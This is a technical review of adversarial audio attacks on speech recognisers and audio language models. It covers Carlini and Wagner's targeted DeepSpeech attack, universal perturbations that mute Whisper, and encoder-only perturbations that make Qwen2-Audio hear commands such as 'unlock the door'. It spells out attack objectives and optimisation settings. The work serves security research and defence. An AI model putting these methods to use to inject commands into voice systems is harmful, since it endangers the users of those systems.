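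Beam search would output "a" here. It moves through the frames with a short list of candidate texts, adds up the probabilities of alignments that lead to the same text, and drops the weakest candidates. A longer list gives better results but takes more time. Engineers often combine these scores with those of a language model, which gives higher scores to likely strings of words. An attacker has to know which decoder the system uses, because an altered recording can fool one decoder but not another.

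### The attack

Carlini and Wagner started from the problem they would ideally have solved:

minimise dB_x(δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t

Here C(x + δ) is the transcript of the altered recording, t is the target sentence, and dB_x(δ) is the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak. The altered samples must also stay within the 16-bit range.

Gradient descent can't handle the condition on the transcript, which stays the same under almost every tiny change to the recording and then jumps to a different text. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

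minimise dB_x(δ) + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t)

The constant c sets the weight given to reaching the target relative to keeping the perturbation quiet. The CTC loss is an imperfect penalty because it reaches zero only when the recogniser is certain of the target, long after the transcript has become correct. In one example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript was correct once the loss fell below 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The target can still be the most probable phrase at that point, because the remaining probability is spread over a vast number of others. The penalty therefore makes perturbations louder than necessary.

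The loudness term causes trouble too. It depends on a single sample, the largest, so each step pushes that sample down while others may grow past it, and the search can swing back and forth without settling. The final version moves the peak into a limit, τ, and minimises the total energy of the perturbation instead:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, t) subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

Carlini and Wagner began with a high limit, τ, on how loud the perturbation could be. Whenever they found a perturbation that worked, they lowered τ and continued from there, until they could find no solution.

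Carlini and Wagner later published code that shows one way to do this, though it differs from the code they used for the paper. At first, the program can change each sample by at most 2,000 units, out of a maximum of 32,768. After each success, it multiplies the limit by 0.8, which lowers it by about 1.9 dB. For a recording that peaks at the maximum, the first limit is 24 dB below the speech, and four successes bring it to 32 dB below.

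### Getting the gradient back to the samples

DeepSpeech first converts the samples in each frame to MFCCs, and researchers had found it hard to optimise a sound through that conversion. Carlini and Wagner needed only the derivative of the conversion, which shows how a small change in each sample would alter the coefficients. They didn't have to rebuild a recording from altered coefficients, as the attack that Gong and Poellabauer criticised did.

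Carlini and Wagner's public code rewrites the conversion from audio to features as a series of mathematical operations. It subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, which strengthens the high frequencies, and cuts the result into overlapping windows of 512 samples that start 320 samples apart. It then computes the energy at each frequency, sums it into mel bands, takes logarithms, applies a cosine transform, and keeps 26 of the resulting values. Each operation has a derivative, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the CTC loss with respect to every sample of the recording.

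DeepSpeech also contains an LSTM, the kind of recurrent layer that kept Gong and Poellabauer from getting a useful gradient for the early part of a clip. Their classifier made a single decision after the last frame, but the CTC loss depends on the output at every frame. This probably helped, because the gradient for an early sample doesn't have to pass through the whole clip.

Carlini and Wagner adjusted all samples of the recording together for up to 5,000 steps, using the Adam optimiser, which sets each sample's step size from a running record of its recent gradients. A single example took about an hour on one graphics card, but computing ten at once cut this to a few minutes each. In a talk on the work, they said the CTC loss was the only change an image attack needs, then listed several practical details. For example, they had to add random noise during the search because rounding the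 finished samples to whole numbers could otherwise undo the attack.

### A thousand sentence swaps

For the main experiment, Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded sentences, and chose ten wrong target transcripts at random for each. They left out targets too long for the clip to produce. They counted an attack as a success only if the system's output matched the target exactly.

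All 1,000 attacks succeeded, but the attack could make the perturbation as loud as each target required. On average, the perturbation was 31 dB quieter than the speech, or about a thirty-fifth of its peak amplitude. The 95% interval ran from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation has more than a sixth of the speech's amplitude. Each additional character in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder.

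Averages aside, Carlini and Wagner's perturbation was only slightly quieter than Gong and Poellabauer's noise, which peaked somewhere between 22 and 28 dB below a full-scale recording. It achieved far more because thousands of corrections had shaped it.

The method also works without CTC. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) replaced the CTC loss with a general transcription error and ran the method for 4,000 steps on 100 clips against several newer recognisers. Two versions of Whisper produced the exact target every time, and a third did so 92% of the time.

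### A loss that stops at the right letter

Carlini and Wagner then looked for quieter perturbations. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but raising the probability of "A" also lowers the CTC loss. An increase from 0.9 to 0.99 in one frame can lower the loss by about 0.1 without affecting the transcript, and the extra perturbation this requires adds to the noise.

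The second loss looks at each frame separately:

loss for one frame = max( highest score of any other symbol − score of the target symbol, 0 )

Once the target symbol leads, the loss for that frame is zero and there is nothing more to gain. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would push the target symbol down; the accompanying explanation fits the order given here.)

Some characters are harder to produce than others. A single constant c has to be large enough for the hardest one, and then it weighs too heavily on the easy ones. Carlini and Wagner therefore gave each position its own constant:

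minimise ‖δ‖² + Σ cᵢ · (loss for frame i) subject to dB_x(δ) ≤ τ

Computing this loss requires an alignment, which assigns a symbol to each frame. Trying every alignment would take far too long, so Carlini and Wagner first ran the CTC attack and used the most likely symbol in each frame of the result. They kept that alignment fixed and started the second search from the CTC perturbation.

The average fell from −31 to −38 dB, less than half the previous amplitude, but the result is reliable only against greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original sentence, but they didn't match the target exactly. The earlier two-frame example shows how this can happen. If the attacker wants silence and the blank leads "a" by 0.6 to 0.4 in both frames, the second loss is already zero and greedy decoding outputs nothing, but beam search still finds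 that "a" is the more likely text.

### Fast text, music and silence

DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, which limits its transcriptions to 50 characters per second, roughly three times the rate of normal speech. Carlini and Wagner reached that limit. At that rate every frame must carry a character, so only one alignment is possible and they could use the second loss directly. In the talk, they made a short remark about people staring at a table transcribe as the first six clauses of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

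They also embedded sentences in five-second clips of classical music, which took 20,000 steps. The distortion averaged −20 dB, which is 11 dB more than in the main experiment, or about three and a half times the amplitude, although they describe it as slightly larger than for speech.

Hiding speech, by making the system transcribe it as silence, was the easiest task and needed a distortion of less than −45 dB. Carlini and Wagner counted any sequence of blanks and spaces as silence, so the attacker could choose between two acceptable symbols in every frame.

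| Attack | Perturbation relative to the speech or music | Share of its peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Any sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 1/35 |
| Any sentence, second loss, greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1/80 |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 1/8 |
| Sentence hidden in music | −20 dB | 1/10 |
| Speech turned into silence | below −45 dB | less than 1/175 |

Carlini and Wagner found that longer recordings were easier to turn into a given sentence. The ease of silencing helps explain why. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep those that nearly spell the target. A short recording may lack the right sounds, in which case the perturbation has to supply them.

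### Why one step is not enough

Carlini and Wagner also tried a single step of the fast gradient sign method, which Gong and Poellabauer had used. It couldn't make DeepSpeech produce a chosen sentence. It can cause untargeted errors, but a longer search causes them with less distortion.

To see why, they measured the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording. One followed the gradient sign, and the other led to an adversarial example they had already found. Near the recording, the loss fell faster along the gradient sign, but it soon levelled off. Along the other line, it kept falling until the transcript matched the target.

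The network's output curves as the recording changes, so a gradient is accurate only close to the point where the attacker computes it. After a short distance, the attacker has to compute a new one. Carlini and Wagner attribute the curvature to the MFCC conversion and the many rounds of the LSTM layer.

An untargeted attack can still succeed despite this, because it needs only one wrong letter. To produce a chosen sentence, the attack must get every letter right at once. If a single large step got each letter right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a 40-letter sentence would come out right only 1.5% of the time.

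Carlini and Wagner conclude that linearity does not hold for audio, and they take this as preliminary evidence that adversarial examples for audio differ from those for images. They plot only one example against one recogniser, which is weak support for so broad a claim. In their talk, they say that most results on images carry over to audio with little modification. The two statements are compatible if the one in the talk is about the optimisation method, which does carry over well. The other would then be about the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for image attacks, a nearly linear response, which doesn't account for targeted attacks on DeepSpeech.

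### Noise, compression and loudspeakers

The attack needs white-box access to the recogniser, and the altered file must be fed directly into it. If a loudspeaker plays the file and a microphone records it, the recogniser no longer produces the target sentence. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that this limits the real-world threat.

Much smaller disturbances, such as random noise too faint to affect the transcript of ordinary speech, can destroy the target transcript of the quietest examples. This happens because the search minimises loudness, so it stops where the target scores only just above other transcripts. Pizarro and colleagues found similar fragility in a modern recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0. They computed perturbations with the model running in 32-bit arithmetic, and every one produced its target. When they switched the model to a 16-bit format called BF16, 83% of the transcripts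 no longer matched the target exactly, although the error rate on clean speech hardly changed. Most of the target still survived, with about 26% of its words wrong.

An attacker who expects a disturbance can prepare for it. Expectation over transformations, a technique from research on images, minimises the average loss over many random versions of the disturbance:

minimise the average over r of [ loss(r(x + δ), t) ]

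Here r is one random disturbance, such as a particular burst of noise. At each step, the attacker draws a new r and computes the gradient for it. After thousands of steps, the perturbation works for most disturbances. Carlini and Wagner used this method to make examples that still work when random noise at −30 dB is added. The perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, roughly three times the amplitude.

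MP3 compression poses a different problem, because it rounds and discards parts of the sound and so has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner used a straight-through estimator. At each step they compressed the altered recording with a real MP3 encoder, ran the recogniser on the result, and computed the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. Each step was probably slightly wrong, but the errors averaged out. To survive compression, the alteration had to be about 15 dB louder, which is more than five times the amplitude.

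Adding these increases to the average of −31 dB would bring the perturbation to about −21 dB for noise and −16 dB for MP3. Carlini and Wagner give no success rate for either experiment and don't say how many recordings they tried, so the figures show only that such examples exist and roughly how much louder the perturbation has to be.

### Can people hear it?

Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, and describe the perturbation as nearly inaudible. They report no listening test. On their web page, however, they call the difference between the two clips subtle and invite visitors to listen closely for it.

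Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) later ran the missing listening test in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They recreated the attack on a different recogniser, Lingvo, and recruited 80 people online. The listeners reported noise in 66% of the altered clips, compared with 19% of the clean ones. They judged an original and its altered version identical 24% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same clip. Qin and colleagues don't give the loudness of these perturbations in decibels, so the results may not apply exactly to the DeepSpeech examples, but they suggest that people usually notice this kind of attack when they listen for it with headphones.

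Comparing peaks makes this perturbation seem quieter than it is, as it did for Gong and Poellabauer's noise. Qin and colleagues note that the method adds a small amount of noise throughout the clip. If that noise stays 31 dB below the speech's peak, and the speech again averages a fifth of its peak, the signal-to-noise ratio is only 17 dB.

For comparison, *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, describes a maximum change of 500 units on the 16-bit scale as fairly perceptible. In a recording that uses the full range, −31 dB corresponds to about 920 units and −38 dB to about 410. Many recordings are quieter, so the same decibel figure corresponds to a smaller change in them.

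Where the noise falls matters as well as how loud it is. A strong tone makes weaker sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. Qin and colleagues calculated, for every moment and frequency of a recording, the level below which a listener should hear nothing. They began with an attack like Carlini and Wagner's, then removed the limit on the peak and penalised only the part of the perturbation that rose above the masking level:

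penalty = average over frequencies of max( level of the perturbation − masking level, 0 )

All 1,000 of their attacks produced the target sentence. Listeners reported noise in 23% of the attacked clips and 19% of the clean recordings, a difference that was not statistically significant. They judged 76% of the attacked clips identical to the original. So perturbations with no limit on their peak were much harder to hear than ones whose peak the attacker had minimised.

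Decibels are still useful for comparing similar noises. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, found that listeners' ratings improved gradually as an added noise became quieter. The drop from −31 to −38 dB is therefore probably a real improvement for listeners, but a perturbation at either level could still be audible.

### Four open questions

Carlini and Wagner ended their paper with four questions. The first was whether such an attack could work over the air. They expected it could, because image attacks already worked on printed pictures as well as files, and the harsher sounds of *Hidden Voice Commands* worked through a loudspeaker.

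They also asked whether universal perturbations exist for speech. An attacker with one could play the same sound over anyone's voice to make the recogniser output the target phrase, without computing a new perturbation for each recording.

Another question was whether one perturbation could make several recognisers output the target sentence. Houdini's clips had garbled Google Voice's output, but making an unknown system output a chosen sentence is much harder.

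Finally, they asked which defences would work on audio. As far as they knew, researchers had tested all existing defences only on images. A method that makes neural networks robust in general should also protect a speech recogniser.

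## Do these attacks work through the air, on unknown models and on the systems of 2026?

Carlini and Wagner needed the recogniser's parameters, and their attack worked only when they fed the altered file directly into it. Researchers have since removed each restriction, but rarely both at once. Perturbations that only cause errors now work through loudspeakers and on recognisers the attacker has never examined. To make a recogniser output a chosen sentence, an attacker usually still needs the parameters of the target model, or at least of its encoder.

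### What speech can hide

In 2019 Qin and colleagues hid perturbations below the masking level of the speech, where a listener should not hear them. To estimate that level, their program cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and looks for peaks in each spectrum that are loud enough to hear and stronger than anything close by. Each peak raises the threshold of hearing around it, with less effect at more distant frequencies. The program adds these effects to the threshold in silence to get the masking level for that window.

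Suppose the masking level from a vowel is 50 dB near 600 Hz but only 10 dB near 5,000 Hz. A listener would not hear a 45 dB perturbation at 600 Hz, but would hear a much weaker one of 20 dB at 5,000 Hz because it exceeds the masking level there by 10 dB.

Masking made the change hard to hear, but listeners could still sometimes detect it. When they compared a clean clip with its altered version and chose the more natural one, they picked the clean clip 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They improved slightly with practice.

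### Simulated rooms

A microphone in a room picks up the direct sound and then its reflections from the walls. Engineers describe a room by its impulse response, the sound a microphone would record after a single click. Combining a recording with that response, an operation called convolution, gives the recording as it would sound in the room. In a room with a single echo, half as strong as the direct sound and 20 milliseconds late, the echo lags by 320 samples at 16,000 samples per second:

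recorded sample n = xₙ + 0.5 · xₙ₋₃₂₀

Every value in the perturbation now arrives twice, and the echo falls on a part of the speech that the attacker didn't design it for. Real rooms have many echoes. In the rooms Qin and colleagues simulated, neither their masked examples nor their version of Carlini and Wagner's attack ever produced the target sentence.

To address this, they used expectation over transformations, which Carlini and Wagner had used against random noise, but simulated a random room at each step instead of adding noise. They computed the perturbations with 1,000 simulated rooms, then tested 100 recordings in 100 new simulated rooms of the same general kind. The attacker therefore knew roughly what kind of room to expect, but not the exact room.

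| Recording | Exact transcript in simulated rooms | Listeners who reported noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 31% | 6% |
| Perturbation computed for many rooms | 63% | 100% |
| Perturbation computed for many rooms, then masked | 50% | 83% |

For clean speech, the middle column gives the share of sentences that the Lingvo recogniser transcribed without a mistake. Echo alone cut that share from 59% to 31%, which is lower than the rate at which the attack produced the attacker's sentence.

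Every listener heard noise in the examples that worked best, and masking reduced the share of listeners who heard it only to 83%. Masking also failed for 19% of the examples, which no longer worked in enough of the training rooms. If the 50% in the table excludes these examples, the overall success rate is about 40%.

This experiment simulated playback instead of using a loudspeaker. The simulation included reflections, but not the distortion of a cheap loudspeaker, the microphone's response or background noise. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not yet work fully over the air.

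### Real loudspeakers

According to Qin and colleagues, Yakura and Sakuma made perturbations in 2018 that worked through the air on real equipment, but only for phrases of two or three words, and in one case the perturbation was stronger than the original recording. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) notes that people can typically hear the attacks that still work when played through a loudspeaker, and looks for ways to make them less noticeable.

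An attacker who only wants errors has an easier job. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes a test in which a laptop played computed noise alongside 25 speech recordings while a phone recorded the result. The researchers then gave the phone's recordings to Qwen2-Audio, the audio language model. Its output was much worse than with uniform random noise of similar strength, as measured by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. This comparison, which Gong and Poellabauer's experiment lacked, shows that the shape of the noise did some of the damage. The test used only one laptop, one phone and one model, so it shows that such noise can work after travelling through the air, but not how reliably.

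### One sound for every recording

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech can't spend minutes on each sentence. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for a single perturbation, v, that would spoil DeepSpeech's transcript of almost anything. Their program works through 5,000 recordings one at a time. If v already spoils a recording's transcript, the program moves on. If not, it searches for a small addition, r:

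minimise c · ‖r‖² − CTC loss(x + v + r, original transcript)

Carlini and Wagner lowered the CTC loss to make a target sentence probable. The minus sign here means that the attacker raises the loss instead, to make the original transcript improbable. The program adds r to v, clips any sample that exceeds the loudness limit, and goes on to the next recording. An addition that helps with one recording may make v fail on another, so the program repeats the whole pass until v works on enough recordings outside the training set.

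An attack counted as a success only if the number of character edits needed to turn the original transcript into the new one was more than half the number of characters in the original. The perturbation succeeded on 89% of new recordings when its peak was about 32 dB below that of the speech, which is close to Carlini and Wagner's average. It still succeeded on 56% at 42 dB below. Random noise with the same peak was far less effective.

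So universal perturbations for speech exist, which answers a question Carlini and Wagner left open, at least for untargeted attacks. This perturbation lasts about nine seconds and starts when the recording starts, which would be hard to arrange in a conversation.

### Silencing Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, found a shorter universal attack, with a specific goal. Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time and stops when it outputs a special marker that means the text has ended. No sound corresponds to this marker, since nobody ever says it. The attacker looks for a short segment of sound, s, that makes Whisper output the marker first, before it has written a word:

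maximise over s the product, over all training recordings x, of P(first output = end marker | s followed by x)

The 0.64-second segment comes before the speech, which stays unchanged. Raina and colleagues computed a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Each segment made the model it was computed for return an empty transcript on 97.8% to 99.7% of the recordings. The average transcript shrank from about 18 words to less than one. A random segment of the same length had no effect.

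The recordings that the segment did not silence were mostly long. For the smallest multilingual model, they averaged 75 words, compared with 18 for the silenced recordings. Even when the segment failed, the model usually left out much of the speech and transcribed the rest normally.

The segments also worked on talks, television broadcasts and volunteers' recordings, silencing Whisper at least 92% of the time. When Whisper was set to translate instead of transcribe, they still silenced the smallest model on 94% or more of recordings in four languages, but they silenced the medium model on only 10.5% of French recordings and 50.7% of German ones. The instruction to translate changes the decoder's starting point, and the attacker had computed the segments for a decoder set to transcribe.

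Raina and colleagues call the segment imperceptible, but that is an overstatement. They limit its amplitude to 0.02 on the usual scale from −1 to 1, or about 655 units of a 16-bit recording, and *WaveGuard* describes 500 units as fairly perceptible. Raina and colleagues expect the segment to sound like static. A listener might well hear two thirds of a second of hiss before someone speaks and ignore it.

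The segment is universal across recordings, but Raina and colleagues consider it unlikely to silence a model it was not made for, because each model has its own acoustic pattern for the end marker. They could compute a segment that silenced several Whisper models if they included all of them in the search.

### Why errors transfer and sentences don't

An attacker who can't examine the target recogniser has to hope that a perturbation made on another model also works on it. Such a perturbation is more likely to cause a mistake than to produce a chosen sentence, because any wrong transcript counts as a mistake. For example, if it has a 0.3 probability of controlling each word, independently of the others, a six-word sentence will contain at least one mistake 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶) but will match the attacker's six chosen words only 0.07% of the time (0.3⁶).

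Targeted perturbations are also fragile. Most of those that Pizarro and colleagues tested failed when the same recogniser used less precise arithmetic. Switching to a recogniser with different training data and a different design is a far bigger change, and Abdullah and colleagues found in 2022 that targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real recognisers.

Causing errors is easier, but the early evidence that these attacks transfer between models is weaker than it looks. Neekhara and colleagues tested their DeepSpeech perturbation on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a different kind of network, and it succeeded 42% of the time at −32 dB and 63% at −30 dB. They compared the perturbation with random noise on DeepSpeech but not on WaveNet, so the rise of 21 percentage points for 2 or 3 dB could mean that WaveNet is sensitive to noise in general.

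*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) includes that check and tests transfer more carefully. Its attack targets live speech, so the attacker must produce a perturbation before hearing the words it will cover. The program transcribes the first second or so of speech, and a language model, Llama 3, predicts how the sentence will continue. A small network then uses the sound and the predicted text to generate three seconds of perturbation in a single pass. The attacker trains this network beforehand with white-box access to a recogniser, in this case a version of wav2vec 2.0.

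At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, this attack raised the word error rate from about 2% to 35.6%. The same network without the text raised it to 15.2%, and white noise changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points. The perturbation covers only three seconds of each recording, so the error rate within those seconds is higher than the overall rate.

The 35.6% error rate applies only if the perturbation starts the instant the program stops listening. In practice, the program needs about 0.6 seconds to generate it. With delays of half a second and one second, Xie and colleagues measured error rates between 11% and 21%, depending on how long the program had listened. The version with text beat the version without it in seven of those eight settings, sometimes by very little.

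It is less clear that the improvement comes from prediction. When Xie and colleagues replaced the language model's guess with the recogniser's own transcript of the words to come, the error rate at the best setting was 23.5%, lower than with the guess. If prediction were the reason, better prediction should have produced a stronger attack. The results also vary a good deal between settings, so part of the difference may come from chance in training.

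For transfer, they trained the network against one recogniser and tested the perturbations on others.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tried to make perturbations transfer better by not adding noise to the recording at all. An encoder, WavLM, turns the speech into vectors. The attacker shifts those vectors slightly, and a vocoder, a network that produces sound from such vectors, builds a new recording from them:

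altered recording = vocoder(encoder(x) + δ)

The attacker looks for the shift that makes the correct transcript least probable for Whisper-small. The total shift is at most a tenth of the size of the original vectors, and a penalty discourages jitter and unnatural high frequencies. The attack raised the word error rate on Whisper-small itself from 4.75% to 75.43%.

Vocoders have improved greatly since 2018, but Gong and Poellabauer's objection to rebuilt recordings still partly applies. Both the rebuilding and the attack change the clip, so comparing it with the original speech measures their combined effect. The limit also applies to the vectors rather than the sound, so a listener may still notice a difference.

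The table shows how far both attacks carried over to other recognisers.

| Computed on | Tested on | Word error rate under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | up to 19% | Xie and colleagues |
| HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | up to 12% | Xie and colleagues |
| wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT | Whisper-small | within about 1.5 points of the 4% for clean speech | Xie and colleagues |
| Whisper-small | Whisper-large | 53% | Liao and colleagues |
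| Whisper-small | wav2vec 2.0 | 42% | Liao and colleagues |
| Whisper-small | HuBERT | 40% | Liao and colleagues |

Xie and colleagues attribute the failure on Whisper to its design. Both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take raw samples and output letters frame by frame, so a disturbance in one frame directly affects the text. Whisper takes a mel spectrogram, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a garbled sound. It was also trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, much of it noisy.

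Liao and colleagues show that perturbations can cross this divide, at least in the other direction. Ordinary added noise mostly failed in their tests too, often leaving the error rates of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 close to normal. Their own attack succeeded, perhaps because, as they argue, it changes features that many recognisers share. It may also have worked on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 simply because they belong to the same family as WavLM, the encoder whose vectors it shifts. That doesn't explain its success against Whisper-large, which still got more than half the words wrong.

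### Audio language models

An audio language model answers questions about a recording or follows spoken instructions, so a successful attack could do more than corrupt a transcript. The most direct attack requires the parameters of the whole model, but Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, showed that the encoder's parameters are enough. This matters because developers often combine a publicly available encoder with a private language model.

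The language model receives nothing of the recording except the encoder's vectors. If those vectors match the ones for a voice saying "unlock the door", the language model should respond as if someone had said it. The attacker therefore generates the command with a speech synthesiser, passes it through the encoder, and looks for one perturbation that pushes any recording towards the same vectors:

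minimise the average over recordings x and frames i of [ 1 − cos(encoder(x + δ)ᵢ, encoder(target)ᵢ) ]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss is zero when every frame points the same way as the corresponding frame of the command. No gradient passes through the language model.

Ziv and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-Audio, with 1,000 recordings from each of three collections. The collections contained audiobook readings, single words lasting a second, and telephone-style requests in American, British and Australian English. They computed one perturbation for each of three commands.

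| Target | Average success | Lowest of the three collections |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 72.8% | 61.0% |
| "Unlock the door" | 92.6% | 85.5% |
| "I will delete your data" | 91.5% | 89.0% |

Random noise with the same limit never produced any of them. These are high rates for an attack that is both universal and targeted. Most earlier attacks on such models either needed a new computation for every recording or gave the attacker little control over the exact words. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* describes noise with the second limitation.

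Ziv and colleagues measured whether Qwen2-Audio transcribed the recording as the target phrase. They did not test whether a model connected to a door would open it. A model might transcribe a command and still refuse to act on it, so *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) measures the two separately. Its attack also uses a different method to avoid notice, shaping the alteration to sound like the natural echo of a room, which a listener expects to hear.

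The attack on Qwen2-Audio also needs the gradients of the encoder in use. If a company trains a public encoder further, a perturbation computed on the public version may no longer work. The evidence on transfer between encoders is discouraging for attackers. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations to turn an encoder's output away from its normal direction. The cosine between the normal and altered outputs fell to 0.50 on the encoder under attack but stayed at or above 0.62 on three others.

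Hussain and colleagues attacked models that take video and text as well as sound. They altered only the soundtrack to make the model give any wrong answer, with white-box access and one perturbation shared by all clips. Without the attack, VideoLLaMA2 correctly answered 95.6% of multiple-choice questions about a set of everyday videos. The strongest attack, which combined six objectives, reduced this to 3.9%, turning 96% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Attacking the encoder alone changed 89% of the correct answers, while directly lowering the probability of the right answer changed only 10%.

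These perturbations are loud. The strongest has a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.2 dB, roughly twice the amplitude of the original soundtrack. The attack on the encoder alone, at −1.8 dB, is still stronger than the sound it alters. Hussain and colleagues describe it as a low distortion because the spectrograms look similar by a measure from image research, but a listener would almost certainly hear it. A soundtrack with this much noise is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The finding is better read as a weakness in how the model combines its inputs, since a bad soundtrack overrode a good picture.

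When Hussain and colleagues moved perturbations between VideoLLaMA2 and two newer models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni, only 1% to 5% of answers changed. But they used an attack objective that, even without transfer, changed only 10% of answers on VideoLLaMA2 and about 5% on the Qwen models. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a stronger attack would transfer.

### After compression

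Phone calls, voice messages and uploaded music nearly always go through lossy compression before reaching a model. Carlini and Wagner gave no success rate for their MP3 examples. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, measured how often a targeted attack still works after compression in three common formats. With white-box access to each model, they compared their attack, which alters the recording inside a neural codec (a compression network), with a conventional one that adds noise to the samples. Both attacks were prepared for compression in the same way and had about the same signal-to-noise ratio.

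| Compression | Attack through a neural codec | Conventional attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 2% | 0% |

The figures are for Qwen2-Audio on 50 spoken banking requests, and an attack counted as successful if the attacker's phrase appeared word for word in the answer. The newer Qwen2.5-Omni was more vulnerable than Qwen2-Audio after AAC compression, with success rates of 54% to 66% on the same task. Heavy compression with Opus at 16 kbps reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-Omni to 36%, from 82% without compression. Attacks on Mandarin speech, in a task with English instructions, worked only about a fifth of the time even on uncompressed files.

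The signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 dB, so the perturbation had roughly half the amplitude of the speech. The words remained easy to understand by a standard measure of intelligibility, but people would probably hear something wrong with the recording. The perturbations also failed on every model except the one they were made for.

It is still unknown whether the encoder attack by Ziv and colleagues survives compression. The attack adds a perturbation to the waveform, and compression can damage that perturbation like any other. Roh and colleagues suggest that the attack trivially survives, because they mistakenly believe it changes the model's internal vectors after the audio arrives.

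### Emotions and voices

Gong and Poellabauer's attack on emotion recognition at best reduced a two-label classifier to about the level of guessing. Facchinetti and colleagues had much more success in 2024 with seven attacks on emotion classifiers for German, Italian and English. The classifiers combined convolutional layers with an LSTM layer and were trained on acted speech. Before the attacks, they were right 91% of the time for German and English and 87% for Italian.

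Even the fast gradient sign method, which Gong and Poellabauer had used, reduced accuracy on German to about 10%. Three stronger white-box attacks reduced accuracy to between 5% and 9% in all three languages. The most damaging attack, which changes only the spectrogram entries that matter most to the decision, reduced it to between 1% and 2%.

Random guessing among the eight emotions in the English collection would be right 12.5% of the time, and more often with the smaller set of emotions the researchers used. Noise that only hid the useful information therefore can't explain an accuracy of 1% or 2%. The attack steered the classifier away from the right answer, an effect that Gong and Poellabauer's results had left in doubt.

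Two of the seven attacks were black-box. One starts from a heavily altered example that the classifier gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping it misclassified. This attack needs only the classifier's decisions, yet it did more damage on German than most of the white-box attacks, though much less on English. Otherwise, results hardly differed between the three languages. White-box attacks hurt accuracy more on male voices in 9 of 15 comparisons, which is close to what chance would give.

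All seven attacks changed the mel spectrogram rather than the recording, so the results are better evidence of how fragile the classifiers are than of what an attacker could do with a sound file. A recording rebuilt from an altered spectrogram does not necessarily produce the same spectrogram. Facchinetti and colleagues also found that people can usually recognise the altered clips because they are noticeably quieter than the originals.

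A successful attack on a speaker verification system can give a stranger access, and the attack may have to work through the air because an impostor may have to play a sound to a device. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the equipment. The researchers used speech from 103 people and played altered recordings in a soundproof studio, through loudspeakers costing about 300, 90 and 50 dollars, to three kinds of recorder 30 centimetres away. They prepared the perturbations with a neural network that simulates replay through such equipment.

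They attacked two verification systems, ECAPA and RawNet, the latter of which takes raw audio samples. They also computed perturbations on groups of systems that left out one of these two, so the attack could be tested on a system not used to compute them. This complements the work of Qin and colleagues, who simulated room echoes but not loudspeakers or microphones. This study used real equipment, but in a studio with little of the noise and echo that an impostor would face at someone's front door.

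## Does training against a speaker classifier hide the speaker?

A voice assistant usually sends the user's speech to a company's servers for transcription, and anyone who obtains that speech can try to recognise the voice without altering the recording. Srivastava and colleagues studied a way to send less information about the speaker. They trained a speech recogniser's encoder against a classifier that tried to identify the speaker, then tested whether a separate attacker could still recognise people. After this training, the classifier could barely identify speakers, but the separate attacker did slightly better than before.

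### An encoder on the user's device

In this design, the user's device runs the encoder and sends only the representation to the cloud, where a decoder turns it into text. The company still learns what the user said, but ideally neither the company nor anyone who steals its data can tell whose voice it was. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, would give stronger guarantees, but Srivastava and colleagues considered it too slow for large neural networks.

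Their own encoder also needs a lot of computation. With 133.5 million parameters, it took 17.6 seconds to process ten seconds of speech on a 40-core processor, though only about 0.15 seconds on a graphics card. A phone could hardly have kept up with live speech, so the experiment tests whether the idea protects anyone rather than whether it was ready for use.

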